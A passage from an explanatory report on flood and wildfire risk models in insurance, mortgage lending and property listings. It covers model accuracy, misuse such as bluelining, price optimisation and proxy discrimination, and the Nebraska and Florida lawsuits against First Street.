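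First Street's estimated losses for homes in federal flood zones were about 1.5 times the average of the other models' estimates. Dusseau and colleagues used First Street's 2021 estimates, and they believe its 2024 estimates, which are higher, are also too high. If they are right, First Street's estimates are poorly calibrated, in addition to any problem they have ranking homes by risk.

Even models that predicted similar total losses disagreed about local losses. In Florida, Dusseau and colleagues compared three models by ZIP code and found that one model's estimates explained between 10% and 47% of the variation in another's. For some ZIP codes, one model predicted losses close to zero while another predicted almost $100 per $1,000 of insurance. They conclude that such models may be suitable for pricing a large pool of policies, but not for people who need to know the risk of one property.

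### Why federal flood maps don't settle the argument

The federal government's flood maps are of limited use for checking these models, because FEMA draws them for regulation and insurance and they leave a lot out. Gold and Steinberg-McElroy (2025) explain in *High-resolution estimates of the US population* that the maps cover flooding from rivers and the sea but not from rain that overwhelms the drains. FEMA studies also tend to skip small streams near the top of a river basin, and about 40% of the contiguous United States has no FEMA flood map at all. Schubert and colleagues add that FEMA updates the maps too rarely to keep up with building and climate change, and that local politics has shaped some of them.

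These gaps affect many people. Gold and Steinberg-McElroy estimate that 13.7 million people live in FEMA's mapped high-hazard zones. The number rises to 24.4 million when they add zones that other researchers estimated from the shape of the land. Those zones ignore levees, so they may overstate the danger in some places. An earlier study that included rain-driven flooding put the number at 40.8 million.

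If a model marks a house as flood-prone and FEMA's map doesn't, the model may be wrong or the map may omit a real danger. Schubert and colleagues cite an earlier comparison between FEMA's maps and the national model that First Street adopted. Agreement was 55% nationwide but only 23% to 33% in built-up areas. Drains are hardest to model in cities, and FEMA's neglect of rain matters most there, so the low figure could reflect errors in either the model or the maps.

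### Wildfire scores after the January 2025 fires

The Palisades and Eaton fires destroyed thousands of homes in Los Angeles County in January 2025, which gave wildfire researchers far more outcomes to study. *Explainable GeoAI for urban wildfire structure loss*, a preprint by Farajpoor and Narimani (2026), uses the state's inspections of 9,883 homes in and around the Palisades Fire, which destroyed 5,566 of them. The researchers trained models on conditions before the fire, including vegetation, slope, building age and the number of buildings nearby.

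They tested the models in two ways. In one, they repeatedly hid a random fifth of the homes from the model during training, so a hidden home usually had neighbours whose fate the model already knew. In the other, they hid whole squares a kilometre across. These are the results for the more flexible of their two main models, an ensemble of decision trees:

| Measure | Random homes hidden | Whole squares hidden |
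|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate | 16% | 32% |

The second column is the relevant one for an insurer, which has to rate neighbourhoods that haven't burned yet. Even those figures probably overstate how well a commercial score would perform, because the model was trained and tested on data from the same fire, in the same wind.

The tree model was also overconfident in the harder test. By Farajpoor and Narimani's measure of calibration, and ignoring any overall shift in its predictions, a home it rated at 90% had a chance of about 82%, and one rated at 10% had a chance of about 18%. A simpler statistical model ranked homes about equally well and was better calibrated, so an insurer wouldn't necessarily gain from buying the more complex one.

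Farajpoor and Narimani had to leave out roofs, eaves, vents and windows because inspectors often couldn't identify them after a fire. Eave type was unknown for 69% of destroyed structures but only 0.3% of undamaged ones, so a model given this field could have treated "unknown" as a sign that a house had burned. Yet these are the features an owner can improve. The Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety inspected more than 250 properties after the fires and found that homes with several protective features were substantially more likely to escape damage than homes with only one (California Wildfire & Forest Resilience Task Force, *New Findings Show Home Hardening and Zone Zero Mitigation Were Key*, 2025).

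The strongest predictor in Farajpoor and Narimani's simpler model was the number of buildings within 100 metres. Kenny, in *Cal Poly Study Finds Building Density Was Strongest Predictor of Home Loss*, reports the same finding from a peer-reviewed study of 15,082 structures in both fires. Burning houses ignite nearby buildings, so two identical houses can face quite different risks. Farajpoor and Narimani recommend their method for screening neighbourhoods but advise against using it to predict what will happen to individual properties.

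There is much less evidence on commercial scores. Insurance Journal's *Fire Danger in LA Is All Around* (2025) reports that about 850 of the homes the Palisades Fire destroyed, or 15%, had only a "moderate" wildfire score from CoreLogic. State or local fire hazard zones covered the whole burned area but, like Model C, couldn't distinguish between the homes inside them.

In addition to its wildfire score, CoreLogic, now called Cotality, sells a score for fire that spreads from house to house. Its analysis of the Eaton Fire, reported by the insurance publication CLM, found that 84% of the properties destroyed or affected had a low-to-moderate wildfire hazard but a high or very high hazard of house-to-house fire. An insurer that had bought only the wildfire score would have missed most of the damage. But the 84% figure doesn't show how many homes with the same pair of scores were unharmed. ZestyAI,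 which sells property-level scores, reports that it had rated more than 3,000 properties in the areas affected by the two fires as elevated risk, but its count doesn't separate the homes that burned from those that survived. A vendor could raise either figure by giving every property a high score.

Newer AI has not solved the problem so far. *Wildfire-SSR* (Ho, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to describe roofs, siding and vegetation from street photographs, and combined the descriptions with satellite images of about 37,000 structures in the two fires. The system sorted each point on the map into one of five classes and scored 0.25, where 1 would mean no misses or false alarms. Part of the difficulty was locating the buildings, for which it scored 0.67. It tended to err towards caution on the more dangerous classes, which reduces misses but may also lead an insurer to refuse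 more homes that would have survived.

All these tests use homes that a fire reached or came close to. They can show how well a model predicts which houses burn once a fire arrives, but not whether the annual chance of a fire on the ridge is 0.4% or 1%, and the insurer's cut-off depends on that difference.

### What the person deciding should see

First Street's help page, *How do I know if my Flood Factor score is accurate?*, cites peer-reviewed research and a panel of experts who approved the methods. This is a good reason to take the model seriously, but its result for a house will still be wrong if it uses the wrong floor height.

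*From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026) describes a mock-up wildfire report that researchers showed to residents of Los Angeles County. The report gives a house a score of 72 out of 100, plus or minus 10, and explains the score, the uncertainty and ways to reduce the risk. The numbers are illustrative, as the researchers had not built a model. The explanations are an improvement on a bare score. The "plus or minus 10" is less helpful, because an underwriter can't tell what ten points mean in dollars or in chances of a fire.

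For the house on the ridge, the underwriter would be better off with something like this:

- **Annual chance of a fire:** 0.4% in one model and 1% in another, with the company's cut-off at 0.5%.
- **What someone has observed:** a new roof, in the owner's photographs.
- **What the model assumed:** the type of vents, from the age of the house.
- **How the model did elsewhere:** its calibration, misses and false alarms in areas that its makers had kept out of the training data.

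An underwriter who sees only one model's estimate of 1% has a clear case for refusal. Seeing the other model's estimate as well would show that the refusal depends on which model the company bought. The true chance could also lie outside the range of the two estimates, since both models may make the same error. A manager setting the cut-off needs the error rates for thousands of homes more than the details of this one, and a planner would get more use from a map showing where flood models disagree.

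Sometimes the uncertainty is cheap to reduce. The one-foot error in the floor height of the house on the river bend changed its expected loss by $320 a year, so a $600 survey would pay for itself in about two years.

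## How can risk predictions be misused in insurance, lending and investment?

People can misuse even accurate predictions, so better data would not prevent every bad decision. An insurer can stop covering a whole valley without looking at the risk scores of the houses in it. A lender can identify a risky loan and sell it to a buyer who is unaware of the risk. Researchers have measured some of these practices across thousands of policies or loans, but for others the evidence is a few complaints, or only the fact that someone would profit.

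### Leaving whole areas

Californians who can't find ordinary home insurance turn to the FAIR Plan, an insurer of last resort. The state legislature created it in 1968, partly to stop insurers from avoiding minority neighbourhoods. Private insurers run it and share its profits and losses. By law it must accept any homeowner the private market refuses, but it pays at most $3 million on a home, according to Insurance Journal's *Luxury Homes Are Raising Risks for California FAIR Plan* (2026). It covers little besides fire, smoke, lightning and explosions, so nearly half its customers buy a second policy for everything else.

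The California FAIR Plan grew from about 140,000 policies in 2016 to nearly 700,000 in June 2026, according to CBS News' *California FAIR Plan rates jump nearly 30%*. A Bloomberg News analysis, published in March 2026 in Insurance Journal's *Even Low-Risk Homes Are Caught Up in California's Climate Insurance Crisis*, found that 14% of the policies covered properties in largely urban zones with low fire risk. Those properties made up 28% of the plan's exposure, so the average policy there carried about 2.4 times as much potential loss as the average policy elsewhere.

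A later analysis, the Los Angeles Times' *'We were panicking.' How homebuyers in low-risk fire areas are being hit* (2026), used the plan's own risk ratings. In 396 ZIP codes, nine out of ten policies added between March 2025 and June 2026 were for low-risk homes. These 11,000 homes and the 138,000 low-risk homes already in the plan would together make up about a fifth of it. That share is higher than Bloomberg's 14%, probably because the two analyses defined low risk differently.

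One of the buyers in the newspaper's account, Alex Hwang, was about to buy a new $700,000 house on a scrubby hillside east of Los Angeles when the builder's agents said they could find no ordinary policy that included fire. He bought one from a "surplus lines" insurer, which is not covered by the state's price controls or guarantee fund. His deductible for fire is $25,000, five times the standard amount.

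Many homes with low ratings ended up in the plan, but these figures don't show that a risk score put them there. By 2022, seven of the state's 12 largest home insurers had reduced or halted new business, according to Stanford University's *California’s home insurance crisis spreads beyond wildfire country* (2026). An insurer that accepts no new customers turns applicants away regardless of their scores. Insurers say they pulled back because regulation kept them from raising rates as fast as their costs rose. An industry spokesman, Mark Sektnan, also told Bloomberg that the plan attracted customers because it was relatively cheap. That explanation has become weaker since October 2026, when the plan raised its rates by an average of 29.1%.

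Some of the low ratings may also be wrong. ZestyAI's *Nearly $1 Trillion in California Homes Labeled "Low Risk"* (2026) claims that 1.2 million California homes have a low federal wildfire rating, or none, but a high rating on the company's own model. As with flood maps, though, either rating could be wrong.

Michael Wara, a co-author of the Stanford research, told ABC7 News in *Wildfire risk drives 84% spike in California home insurance costs* that the low-risk 80% of the market was "doing fine". But his team also found that the share of new mortgages relying on the FAIR Plan in low- and moderate-risk ZIP codes was twice the plan's overall market share. Both can be true if existing customers mostly keep their policies while home buyers have to find new ones.

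There are also signs of recovery. *California FAIR Plan Residential Enrollment Declines* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the plan lost a net 4,951 residential policies in October 2026, the first monthly fall on record. The state insurance department partly credits reforms that let insurers use catastrophe models to set rates if they commit to covering more homes in fire-prone areas. If the department is right, wider use of risk predictions helped bring some insurers back.

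Insurers have also withdrawn coverage outside California. Kamilaris, Padubidri and colleagues (2025), in *GAEA*, describe a mapping tool that estimates natural hazards across Cyprus. They report that wildfire risk there had led to a halt in insurance for properties, particularly wooden ones, in mountainous regions. They don't say how many homes were affected or whether insurers relied on any particular model.

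### The case for charging by risk

Suppose an insurer covers one house with an expected annual wildfire loss of $200 and another with $3,000, and has to charge both owners the same premium. Ignoring expenses, it breaks even at $1,600 each. The first owner then pays eight times her expected loss, while the second pays about half of his and so has less reason to clear his brush or choose a safer town. A competitor that can distinguish between the houses will offer the first owner a $300 premium, leaving the original insurer to cover the second house for $1,400 less than its expected loss.

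California has a subsidy like this. After the January 2025 fires, regulators approved a $1 billion charge on insurers to support the FAIR Plan, and insurers may pass half of it to their customers, according to United Policyholders' *Inside California’s Home Insurance Squeeze*. Some of those customers live far from any forest. The Los Angeles Times' *From Watts to L.A. wildfires* (2026) cites research finding that capped rates make low-risk towns such as Coalinga subsidise expensive, fire-prone places such as Pacific Palisades.

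A price based on risk can also reward an owner for reducing that risk. Phil Burton, a Napa County homeowner, told CBS News that his annual premium had approached $10,000 after his insurer dropped his wildfire coverage and he moved to the FAIR Plan. He made his house more fire-resistant, documented the work and found a policy with Mercury for less than half as much. This is only one case, but a refusal based on ZIP code would have given him no reason to do the work.

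The argument for pricing actual risk depends on the quality of the predictions. Nguyen, in *Tracking the Growth of Residential Exposure in California's FAIR Plan*, warns that if the models approved by the state measure wildfire risk badly, California will go back to mispricing it. Even an accurate price can be more than a family can afford. The Stanford researchers support pricing actual risk, but they also see evidence that the reforms meant to make insurance available are making it less affordable. A government can help families who can't afford the price with a visible subsidy, which leaves the price in place as a warning of the risk.

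### Bluelining

Critics use the term "bluelining" for banks and insurers pulling back from places they consider exposed to climate risk. The name comes from redlining, in which American lenders marked neighbourhoods, often Black ones, as unfit for loans. The Greenlining Institute (2023), which campaigns on the issue, argues that the pattern of bluelining appears to overlap with that of redlining and could again exclude poor communities and communities of colour. It also concedes that there is limited concrete evidence of how common bluelining is.

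California's wildfire zones do not fit the comparison neatly. California Policy Lab's *Navigating California's Wildfire Insurance Challenge* found that communities with high fire risk and heavy dependence on the FAIR Plan are, on average, older and less racially diverse than the rest of the state, with more homeowners. These averages can hide poor mountain towns, and they don't describe who lives in floodplains.

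The term also covers two different kinds of decision. A bank that charges more for a house because it is likely to flood is responding to that house's risk, even if the result is unwelcome. But if the bank refuses a house on high ground because the rest of its ZIP code floods, it makes much the same mistake as the redliners, who judged borrowers by their neighbours. An investigator needs the prediction for the individual house, as well as the map of refusals, to tell which has happened.

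### Dropping a house over a photograph

Insurers that assess each house separately can still misjudge its risk, especially if they look only at the roof from above. Image software may mistake algae stains for decay, or a shadow for a hole. It may also analyse a photograph taken before the owner replaced the roof, or one of the house next door.

A fairly accurate system can still make a lot of these mistakes, because most roofs are sound. Imagine an insurer with 10,000 houses, of which 500 have bad roofs. Its software finds 90% of the bad roofs and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones:

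| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad roof | 450 | 50 |
| Sound roof | 475 | 9,025 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise that the software is right about nearly 95% of the houses. But if the insurer sends a non-renewal notice to every flagged owner, more than half the notices go to people with sound roofs. The insurer could avoid nearly all of these errors by inspecting the 925 flagged houses first, which costs far less than inspecting all 10,000.

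Insurers have a reasonable case for using the photographs, which let them check every house each year. Kingsley (2026) reports in *As climate models evolve, lenders and insurers face burning questions* that advanced analytics help insurers find overlooked hazards but also fuel debate over non-renewals.

A roofer's report can prove that an insurer misread one roof, but not whether such errors are rare. A regulator would need to inspect a random sample of the houses the software flagged and another of the houses it passed. Without those samples, complaints about aerial images are evidence only that the problem exists, and the figure of 475 in the table is illustrative.

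### Charging what the customer will bear

An insurer can predict the risk to a house and also how likely its owner is to leave the insurer if her premium goes up. Using the second prediction to set prices is called price optimisation.

Suppose two neighbours have identical houses, and each policy costs the insurer $1,600 a year in expected losses and expenses. It is considering whether to charge $2,000 or $2,200:

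| Owner | Chance of staying at $2,000 | Average profit | Chance of staying at $2,200 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely compares prices | 98% | $392 | 96% | $576 |
| Compares prices every year | 90% | $360 | 55% | $330 |

The insurer makes the most money by charging the first owner $200 more than the second, although their houses are equally likely to burn. It would be false to tell her that the increase reflects wildfire risk.

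Homeowners with a mortgage usually have to buy insurance, whereas airline customers can decide not to fly. The people least likely to compare insurance prices may also include those who find it hardest, such as the very old. Both points weaken a defence insurers could offer, which is that they are giving a discount to people who threaten to leave, as shops and airlines do.

In American consumer lending, courts have taken a stricter view. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, explain that when a pricing practice produces a gap between legally protected groups, lenders can justify the gap only by differences in creditworthiness, and that courts have rejected "market forces" as an excuse. They expect the same principle to apply to algorithmic pricing, though nobody has yet tested this in court.

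Outsiders cannot easily prove that an insurer prices this way, because a premium well above the expected loss may reflect either the customer's reluctance to shop around or the insurer's uncertainty about that loss. The California insurers that charged extra for houses with higher wildfire scores, for example, did so because they had only coarse information. An investigator would have to look inside the pricing system to see whether it predicts which customers will leave.

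### Proxy discrimination

Proxy discrimination is unequal treatment of a protected group through data that stand in for group membership. An insurer that never asks about race may still use ZIP codes, and in a segregated city ZIP codes contain a lot of information about race.

In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) examined quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. After controlling for risk and geography, they found that every insurer quoted more in minority ZIP codes than in comparable white ones, by $34 to $158 a year. They then used a standard test for proxies, which fits a simple formula to the prices twice, once without race and once with it. If the weight on a rating factor changes when race is added, the factor was partly a proxy for race.

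The usual version of this test found no proxy discrimination at any of the 34 companies. Huang and Hooker argue that it could hardly have done otherwise, because it treats the two fits as independent when both use the same list of prices. Suppose each weight has a standard error of $10. If the fits were independent, the difference between the weights would have a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about $14, and a shift of $6 would look like noise. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.98, the standard error of the difference is

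√(10² + 10² − 2 × 0.98 × 10 × 10) = $2,

and the same $6 shift is three standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. With the corrected formula, Huang and Hooker found a statistically significant shift at all 34 insurers, and at 16 it was also large enough to exceed their threshold for practical importance. They present this as an illustration of the method, because they had data on ZIP codes rather than customers and had to use a stand-in for race. It would not be enough to convict any one company.

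Coots and colleagues had much better data, from an American online lending platform. The data covered 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, including repayments and all the information the platform's underwriting model used. Software approved and priced every loan without human involvement and did not use race or gender.

Coots and colleagues compared profits rather than default rates, because default rates can differ between groups even when a lender is fair. Suppose a lender accepts everybody with a default risk below 10%. If most of the accepted borrowers in one group have a 2% risk and most in another have an 8% risk, the second group will default more often under the same rule. But if the lender prices risk correctly, it should earn about the same return from each group, so an unusually high return from one group suggests that it overcharged that group.

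The platform earned 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. It earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Relative to their risk, women therefore paid more than men. Black borrowers paid less than other racial groups, which is the opposite of what people usually expect from a biased algorithm.

Coots and colleagues checked two other explanations for the gaps. The lender's target returns were among the highest for Black borrowers and men, so it was not simply accepting lower returns from safer groups. The same gaps appeared when the researchers simulated every approved applicant taking the first offer, which suggests that they did not arise because those groups were better at shopping around.

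The remaining possible cause was the risk model. The platform withheld its actual risk score, so the researchers built their own model from the same inputs. Their model underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and slightly overestimated women's. The platform's actual interest rates were consistent with these errors. Among borrowers paying the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

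Adding race and gender to the model corrected the miscalibration. The model ranked borrowers hardly any better (the AUC went from 0.665 to 0.667), but its predictions matched the observed defaults in every group. With that model, approval rates would rise by about 1.5 percentage points for women and fall by 3 points for Black applicants, whose average interest rate would go up by 0.8 points. Lenders could not legally use this model, because American fair lending law prohibits them from using race or gender in these decisions.

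No model can satisfy everybody here. Suppose, for example, that 100 women and 100 men submit identical loan applications, and that 8 of the women and 12 of the men will default. The bank from the earlier mortgage example refuses anyone with a default risk above 9.1%.

| | Model without gender | Model with gender |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk for women | 10% | 8% |
| Predicted risk for men | 10% | 12% |
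| Decision | Refuse everyone | Lend to the women, refuse the men |
| Same answer for identical applications? | Yes | No |
| Prediction correct for each group? | No | Yes |

The model without gender predicts the right total number of defaults, 20 among 200 people, but it denies women loans that they should have got. The model with gender fixes that, but it refuses a man while approving his sister, whose application is otherwise identical. Better mathematics cannot resolve this conflict as long as men and women differ in ways that the application doesn't capture. A lender could look for the missing information, such as whether a borrower has relatives who would help in a bad month, but Coots and colleagues doubt that such information would be easy to identify or collect.

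Their audit covers only the prices of loans that one lender made, so it could not detect discrimination in whom the lender refused. The platform had to infer race and gender from names and other clues. Other studies of technology-based lending have reached different conclusions about race. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, in *Consumer Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, found smaller unexplained price gaps at mortgage lenders that relied heavily on technology. Fuster and colleagues, whom Huang and Hooker cite, found gaps as large as those at traditional lenders. There is no general answer to whether an algorithm discriminates less than a loan officer, so each lender's results need checking.

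Pricing can make insurance unfair even after an insurer has fixed its risk model. Huang and Hooker cite research in which price optimisation undid the fairness of the underlying cost model. If one group shops around less, its members can end up paying more for the same predicted loss.

### Mortgage lenders in fire-prone areas

Haupert and Keenan (2026) examined more than 730,000 California mortgage applications from 2018 to 2020 and found that different kinds of lender respond differently to wildfire risk (reported in Kaufman, 2026, *Homebuyers in Wildfire-Prone Areas Get Better Mortgage Deals Online*). They used a federal index to sort neighbourhoods by wildfire risk.

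At traditional lenders, the odds of approval were about 15% lower in high-risk neighbourhoods than in those with essentially no risk. If such a lender approved 80% of applications in a safe area, it would approve about 77% in a high-risk one (odds of 3.4 to 1 instead of 4 to 1). Traditional lenders also charged higher interest as the risk increased.

Online lenders approved applications at much the same rate everywhere. After accounting for differences between borrowers, loans and neighbourhoods, the researchers found that these lenders charged slightly less in the riskiest areas, which Haupert called "counterintuitive".

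The study can't show whether the traditional lenders were being prudent or bluelining, or whether the online lenders were being generous or careless. The index rates whole census tracts, so a "high-risk" application may have been for a fairly safe house. The researchers knew what the lenders decided but not which predictions, if any, the lenders had seen. A loan officer who remembers the last fire may turn down an application without using any model. The data also end before the 2025 fires, after which lenders may have changed their policies. Haupert acknowledges that learning which approach better matched the real losses would require following the mortgages for years.

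### Passing hazardous loans to others

Lenders can sell the loans they make. In the United States, the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy many mortgages, and taxpayers stand behind the companies' obligations. Selling loans is normal and gives lenders money for new ones, but it can also remove their reason to care whether a home floods years later.

The earlier mortgage applicant had a 9.8% chance of default once the bank had allowed for the hazard. With $6,000 to gain and $60,000 to lose, the bank can expect this from keeping the loan:

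0.902 × $6,000 − 0.098 × $60,000 = −$468.

So the lender should refuse the loan. But if it can sell the loan next month at a profit of $2,000, and the buyer pays the same price for loans on the river as for loans on the hill, it should approve. The expected loss then passes to the buyer, who may not know about it.

A lender misuses risk predictions when it uses hazard data to choose which loans to sell, and the buyer can't see the data or doesn't adjust the price for them. A lender that sells every loan isn't misusing predictions in this way, but it has little incentive to look at the hazard, and the result for the buyer may be just as bad.

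Whether lenders unload hazardous loans is in dispute. NYU Shanghai's *The Washington Post Covers LOUD’s Latest Research on Climate Risk*, an account of Haupert and Keenan's work published by Haupert's own university, suggests resale as one possible reason for the gap between online and traditional lenders, since online lenders often sell their loans soon after making them. It doesn't test this explanation, and online lenders could also behave differently because they have no staff living near the fires. Better evidence would come from comparing loans just below the maximum size that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may buy with loans just above it. If lenders were deliberately passing on risk, they should be more willing to lend in dangerous places just below the limit than just above it.

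Researchers also disagree about how much risk there is to pass on. Biswas, Hossain and Zink (2023) found in *California Wildfires, Property Damage, and Mortgage Repayment* that the rate of serious delinquency (payments at least 90 days late) was 4 percentage points higher for houses damaged by wildfire than for houses one to two miles outside the fire. The rate of early repayment was 16 points higher. If an owner uses the insurance payout to clear the mortgage, for instance, the investor gets the money back but loses years of interest.

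*Housing Mortgage Markets with Fire Risk* (2024), however, reports fewer mortgage terminations in areas hit by wildfire, and higher house prices five years later. This may not conflict with the earlier result, which is about damaged houses rather than whole areas. Most houses in an area may survive a fire, and the burned ones may be rebuilt larger and newer. But that recovery depends on insurance payouts, and the same study questions whether insurers can absorb the expected losses without seriously rethinking their prices. A mortgage investor who is reassured by past recoveries is therefore assuming that homeowners in future fires will also be well insured.

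### Investors who know first

A private prediction can be worth a lot of money to someone who trades in houses or mortgages. Suppose an investor's model shows that the annual flood loss on a street is $1,500 higher per house than everyone believes. At a discount rate of 5%, that extra loss, continuing indefinitely, has a present value of $30,000. If she owns houses there, she can sell them before the news gets out, and each buyer overpays by about $30,000. If the model shows that a street is safer than people think, she can buy from residents who don't know their houses are worth more.

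Hazard data may already be useful for this kind of trading. In Cyprus, an estate agent gave Kamilaris and colleagues the sale prices of 30,000 properties, and adding the researchers' geographical data to a model improved its price predictions by 3% to 5%. Those data also included features such as distance to the beach, so the improvement may have had little to do with hazard. Nobody in the study used the improved predictions to gain an advantage over residents, and the tool was also open to owners, about 500 of whom visited it. The suspicion that investors secretly trade on flood predictions still rests on their motive for doing so, and such trading would be difficult to detect because investors sell houses and mortgages for many reasons.

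Investors can reasonably argue that they paid for the research and that their trades push prices towards the true risk, which eventually alerts everyone else. But residents learn about the risk only after the investor has sold. The investor probably owned a small share of the property on many streets, while a family may have most of its savings in one house. Publishing scores on property websites would narrow the information gap, but it would create other problems.

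### Changing the inputs

An employee who dislikes a risk score can sometimes change it by altering the inputs. An underwriter whose bonus depends on sales might record an "unknown" roof as tile and run the model again. For the house on the river bend, raising the recorded floor height by one foot cut the expected annual loss by $320, although the house itself had not changed. During the American mortgage boom before 2008, some brokers and loan officers overstated applicants' incomes to get loans approved.

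An honest correction looks much the same on a computer as a dishonest one. The owner on the ridge really did replace his roof, and his underwriter should update the file. A record of who changed what, with a photograph or certificate attached, helps to tell honest changes from dishonest ones. An auditor can also check whether files cluster just within the cut-off, as California rate requests do at 6.9%. Clustering doesn't prove dishonesty, though, because owners who narrowly miss a cut-off have the most reason to send in corrections.

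Honest corrections can distort the predictions too if staff make them in only one direction. Suppose the records make 100 houses look more dangerous than they are and another 100 look safer. Owners in the first group complain and staff correct their records, but nobody in the second group complains about a low premium, so those records stay wrong. Every correction was accurate, but the insurer's total predicted losses are now too low.

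Managers can do something similar by choosing between models. If one model puts the expected annual loss on the ridge at $1,200 and the other puts it at $3,000, a company could show the higher figure to the regulator when it wants to raise rates and the lower one to investors when it wants to look safe. A company can have legitimate reasons to use different models for different purposes, but it should be able to give those reasons without mentioning which answer it preferred.

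### Blaming the model

After Standard Guaranty lowered its wildfire score cut-off, it could have accurately told a newly ineligible owner that her score was too high without mentioning that she lost her policy because the company had changed its rule. The company made the change openly, and there is no evidence that it misled anyone, but the case shows how easily a firm could use a score to avoid explaining its own decisions.

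Some firms may be unable to explain the model even if they want to. Kamilaris and colleagues found that banks and insurers in Cyprus could not understand the usual measures of AI performance. Plain statements worked better, such as a claim that the model had predicted 90% of the past decade's landslides. But this claim leaves out false alarms. A bank manager who repeats the 90% figure to a refused borrower may sincerely believe it justifies the refusal.

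Firms have legitimate reasons for keeping parts of a model private, including trade secrets and the risk that applicants will learn to game it. But an insurer can still tell an owner what the cut-off is, when it last changed and which manager approved it.

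## Who answers for a public climate score that affects house sales?

A homeowner who loses her insurance at least knows which company to complain to. If a buyer decides not to buy a house because of a flood score on a property website, the seller may never have dealt with the company that calculated the score, and the buyer doesn't owe her an explanation. Two American states are suing First Street over scores like these.

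### From Zillow's listings to the courts

First Street published its flood scores, which run from 1 to 10, in June 2020, when it was still a non-profit foundation. Property websites soon began to display them beside photographs and prices. Zillow added them in September 2024. According to the *Complaint* that the Nebraska Attorney General's Office filed in August 2026, Zillow called the tool a "critical factor in home-buying decisions". In 2024, the foundation sold its models to a for-profit company, First Street Technology, which has many of the same executives.

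Estate agents complained that the scores put "big, scary warnings" on houses. Art Carter runs the California Regional Multiple Listing Service, a database that agents use to share listings. He objected that the scores gave whole neighbourhoods a 50% chance of flooding within a year and a 99% chance within five, even though they had not flooded for 40 or 50 years.

If his account is right, those predictions were almost certainly wrong. A house with a 50% chance of flooding every year has about a one in a trillion chance of staying dry for 40 years (0.5^40). Climate change can't easily explain the difference, because a house with even odds of staying dry for 40 years has an annual flood risk of about 1.7%, and that risk would need to have grown roughly thirtyfold to reach 50%. Small floods that nobody recorded might explain part of the difference.

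Zillow took the scores off its listings in late 2025, after Carter's organisation objected, and left a link to First Street's website. Redfin publicly committed to keeping them, and Realtor.com was still displaying them in March 2026.

On June 24, 2026, MSCI, which sells data and indexes to investors, announced that it was buying First Street. *MSCI acquires climate risk data and analytics provider First Street* (Jain, 2026) gives the price as $120 million in cash, with more to follow if revenue reaches certain levels. MSCI (2026) announced the completion of the purchase on August 3. MSCI therefore already owned First Street when Nebraska sued on August 27, although the state's lawyers described the purchase as unfinished. Florida sued on October 23.

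By early November, journalists had reported no ruling in either case and no answer from First Street in court. MSCI did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *Florida Sues Climate Modeler First Street Over Home Risk Scores* (2026).

### What the states allege

No court has tested the states' claims. The Nebraska Attorney General's Office accepts that every model makes errors, and objects mainly to the advertising. It alleges that First Street marketed its scores as "accurate and reliable at the property level" without telling buyers how uncertain the scores were, or how far they differed from other models and from past insurance claims. Nebraska's lawyers argue that a practice is deceptive if it has a tendency to mislead. On that test, the state could win even if the scores were as good as anyone could make them, but probably not just by showing that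 one score was badly wrong.

Some of the alleged errors are plain mistakes of fact. One owner found that First Street's map showed a ditch running through the house. The company's page for South Sioux City, Nebraska, about 1,000 miles from the sea, listed coastal flooding as a danger. Its wildfire page for the town of McCook praised Seattle's investment in wildfire control and listed 34 infrastructure facilities as at risk, although it gave the town's total as 32. First Street later corrected that page. These mistakes suggest that nobody read the pages before publication, though the mention of Seattle doesn't show that any house's score was wrong.

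Anyone can see a score for free. Nebraska alleges, however, that buyers must sign up for a trial or pay to see the details behind it, such as the flood history and the damage forecast, while First Street advertises its results as "transparent". According to WLRN's *Uthmeier*, Florida accepts that the company may keep its data private but argues that it can't also claim to be transparent.

Both states also object to First Street's stated policy that "as a rule" it does not change scores in response to individual requests. An owner who buys a full report can enter better details about her house and get a revised estimate, but the public score stays the same.

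WLRN reports that Florida is suing First Street on two counts under the state's consumer protection law. The penalties are $10,000 for each violation, or $15,000 if the target was elderly or disabled. *Florida demanda a First Street sus puntajes engañosos de riesgo climático*, in Diario Las Américas, describes one of the state's examples, a house in Oldsmar, near Tampa. First Street scored the house 7 out of 10, while FEMA puts it in the lowest flood category.

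Both states rely heavily on such differences from FEMA's maps, but this part of their case is weaker. In South Sioux City, First Street rates 1,461 properties as having major or higher flood risk, while FEMA places only 91 in its high-hazard zones. But Nebraska's lawyers also state that heavy rain is the main cause of flooding in the state, and FEMA's maps leave out rain that overwhelms the drains, so FEMA's count is probably too low. That doesn't show that First Street's count is right. First Street acknowledges that its reconstructions of past floods also exclude heavy rain, so it can't use them to confirm its scores for Nebraska's main type of flooding.

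The Nebraska Attorney General's Office also makes a logical error. First Street gave a house in Omaha a score of 6 and a 74% chance of flooding over 30 years. According to its documentation, properties with at least a 99% chance score 6 or higher, and the state concludes that a 6 must mean at least 99%. But that rule doesn't prevent a property with a lower chance from also scoring 6. A 74% chance over 30 years is about 4.4% a year, and a house with that chance would stay dry for 40 years about one time in six. Forty dry years would be weak evidence against this prediction, though they are overwhelming evidence against the ones that worried Carter.

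The states have better evidence in a comparison of seven flood models by Dusseau and colleagues, which suggested that First Street's loss estimates were too high. Nebraska's lawyers quote another of its findings, that First Street predicted 1.38 times as many flooded properties as federal insurance claims would suggest. They also cite the 24% agreement between two flood models in Los Angeles, but misread it as the chance that the models agree about a particular property.

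The claim that First Street pushed up insurance premiums has little support so far. Nebraska's homeowners paid nearly twice as much for insurance in 2020 as in 2007, but First Street's flood scores became public only in June 2020. Ordinary home insurance also doesn't cover floods. First Street lists the insurer Allstate as a client, but that doesn't show how Allstate uses the data.

### The case for publishing the scores

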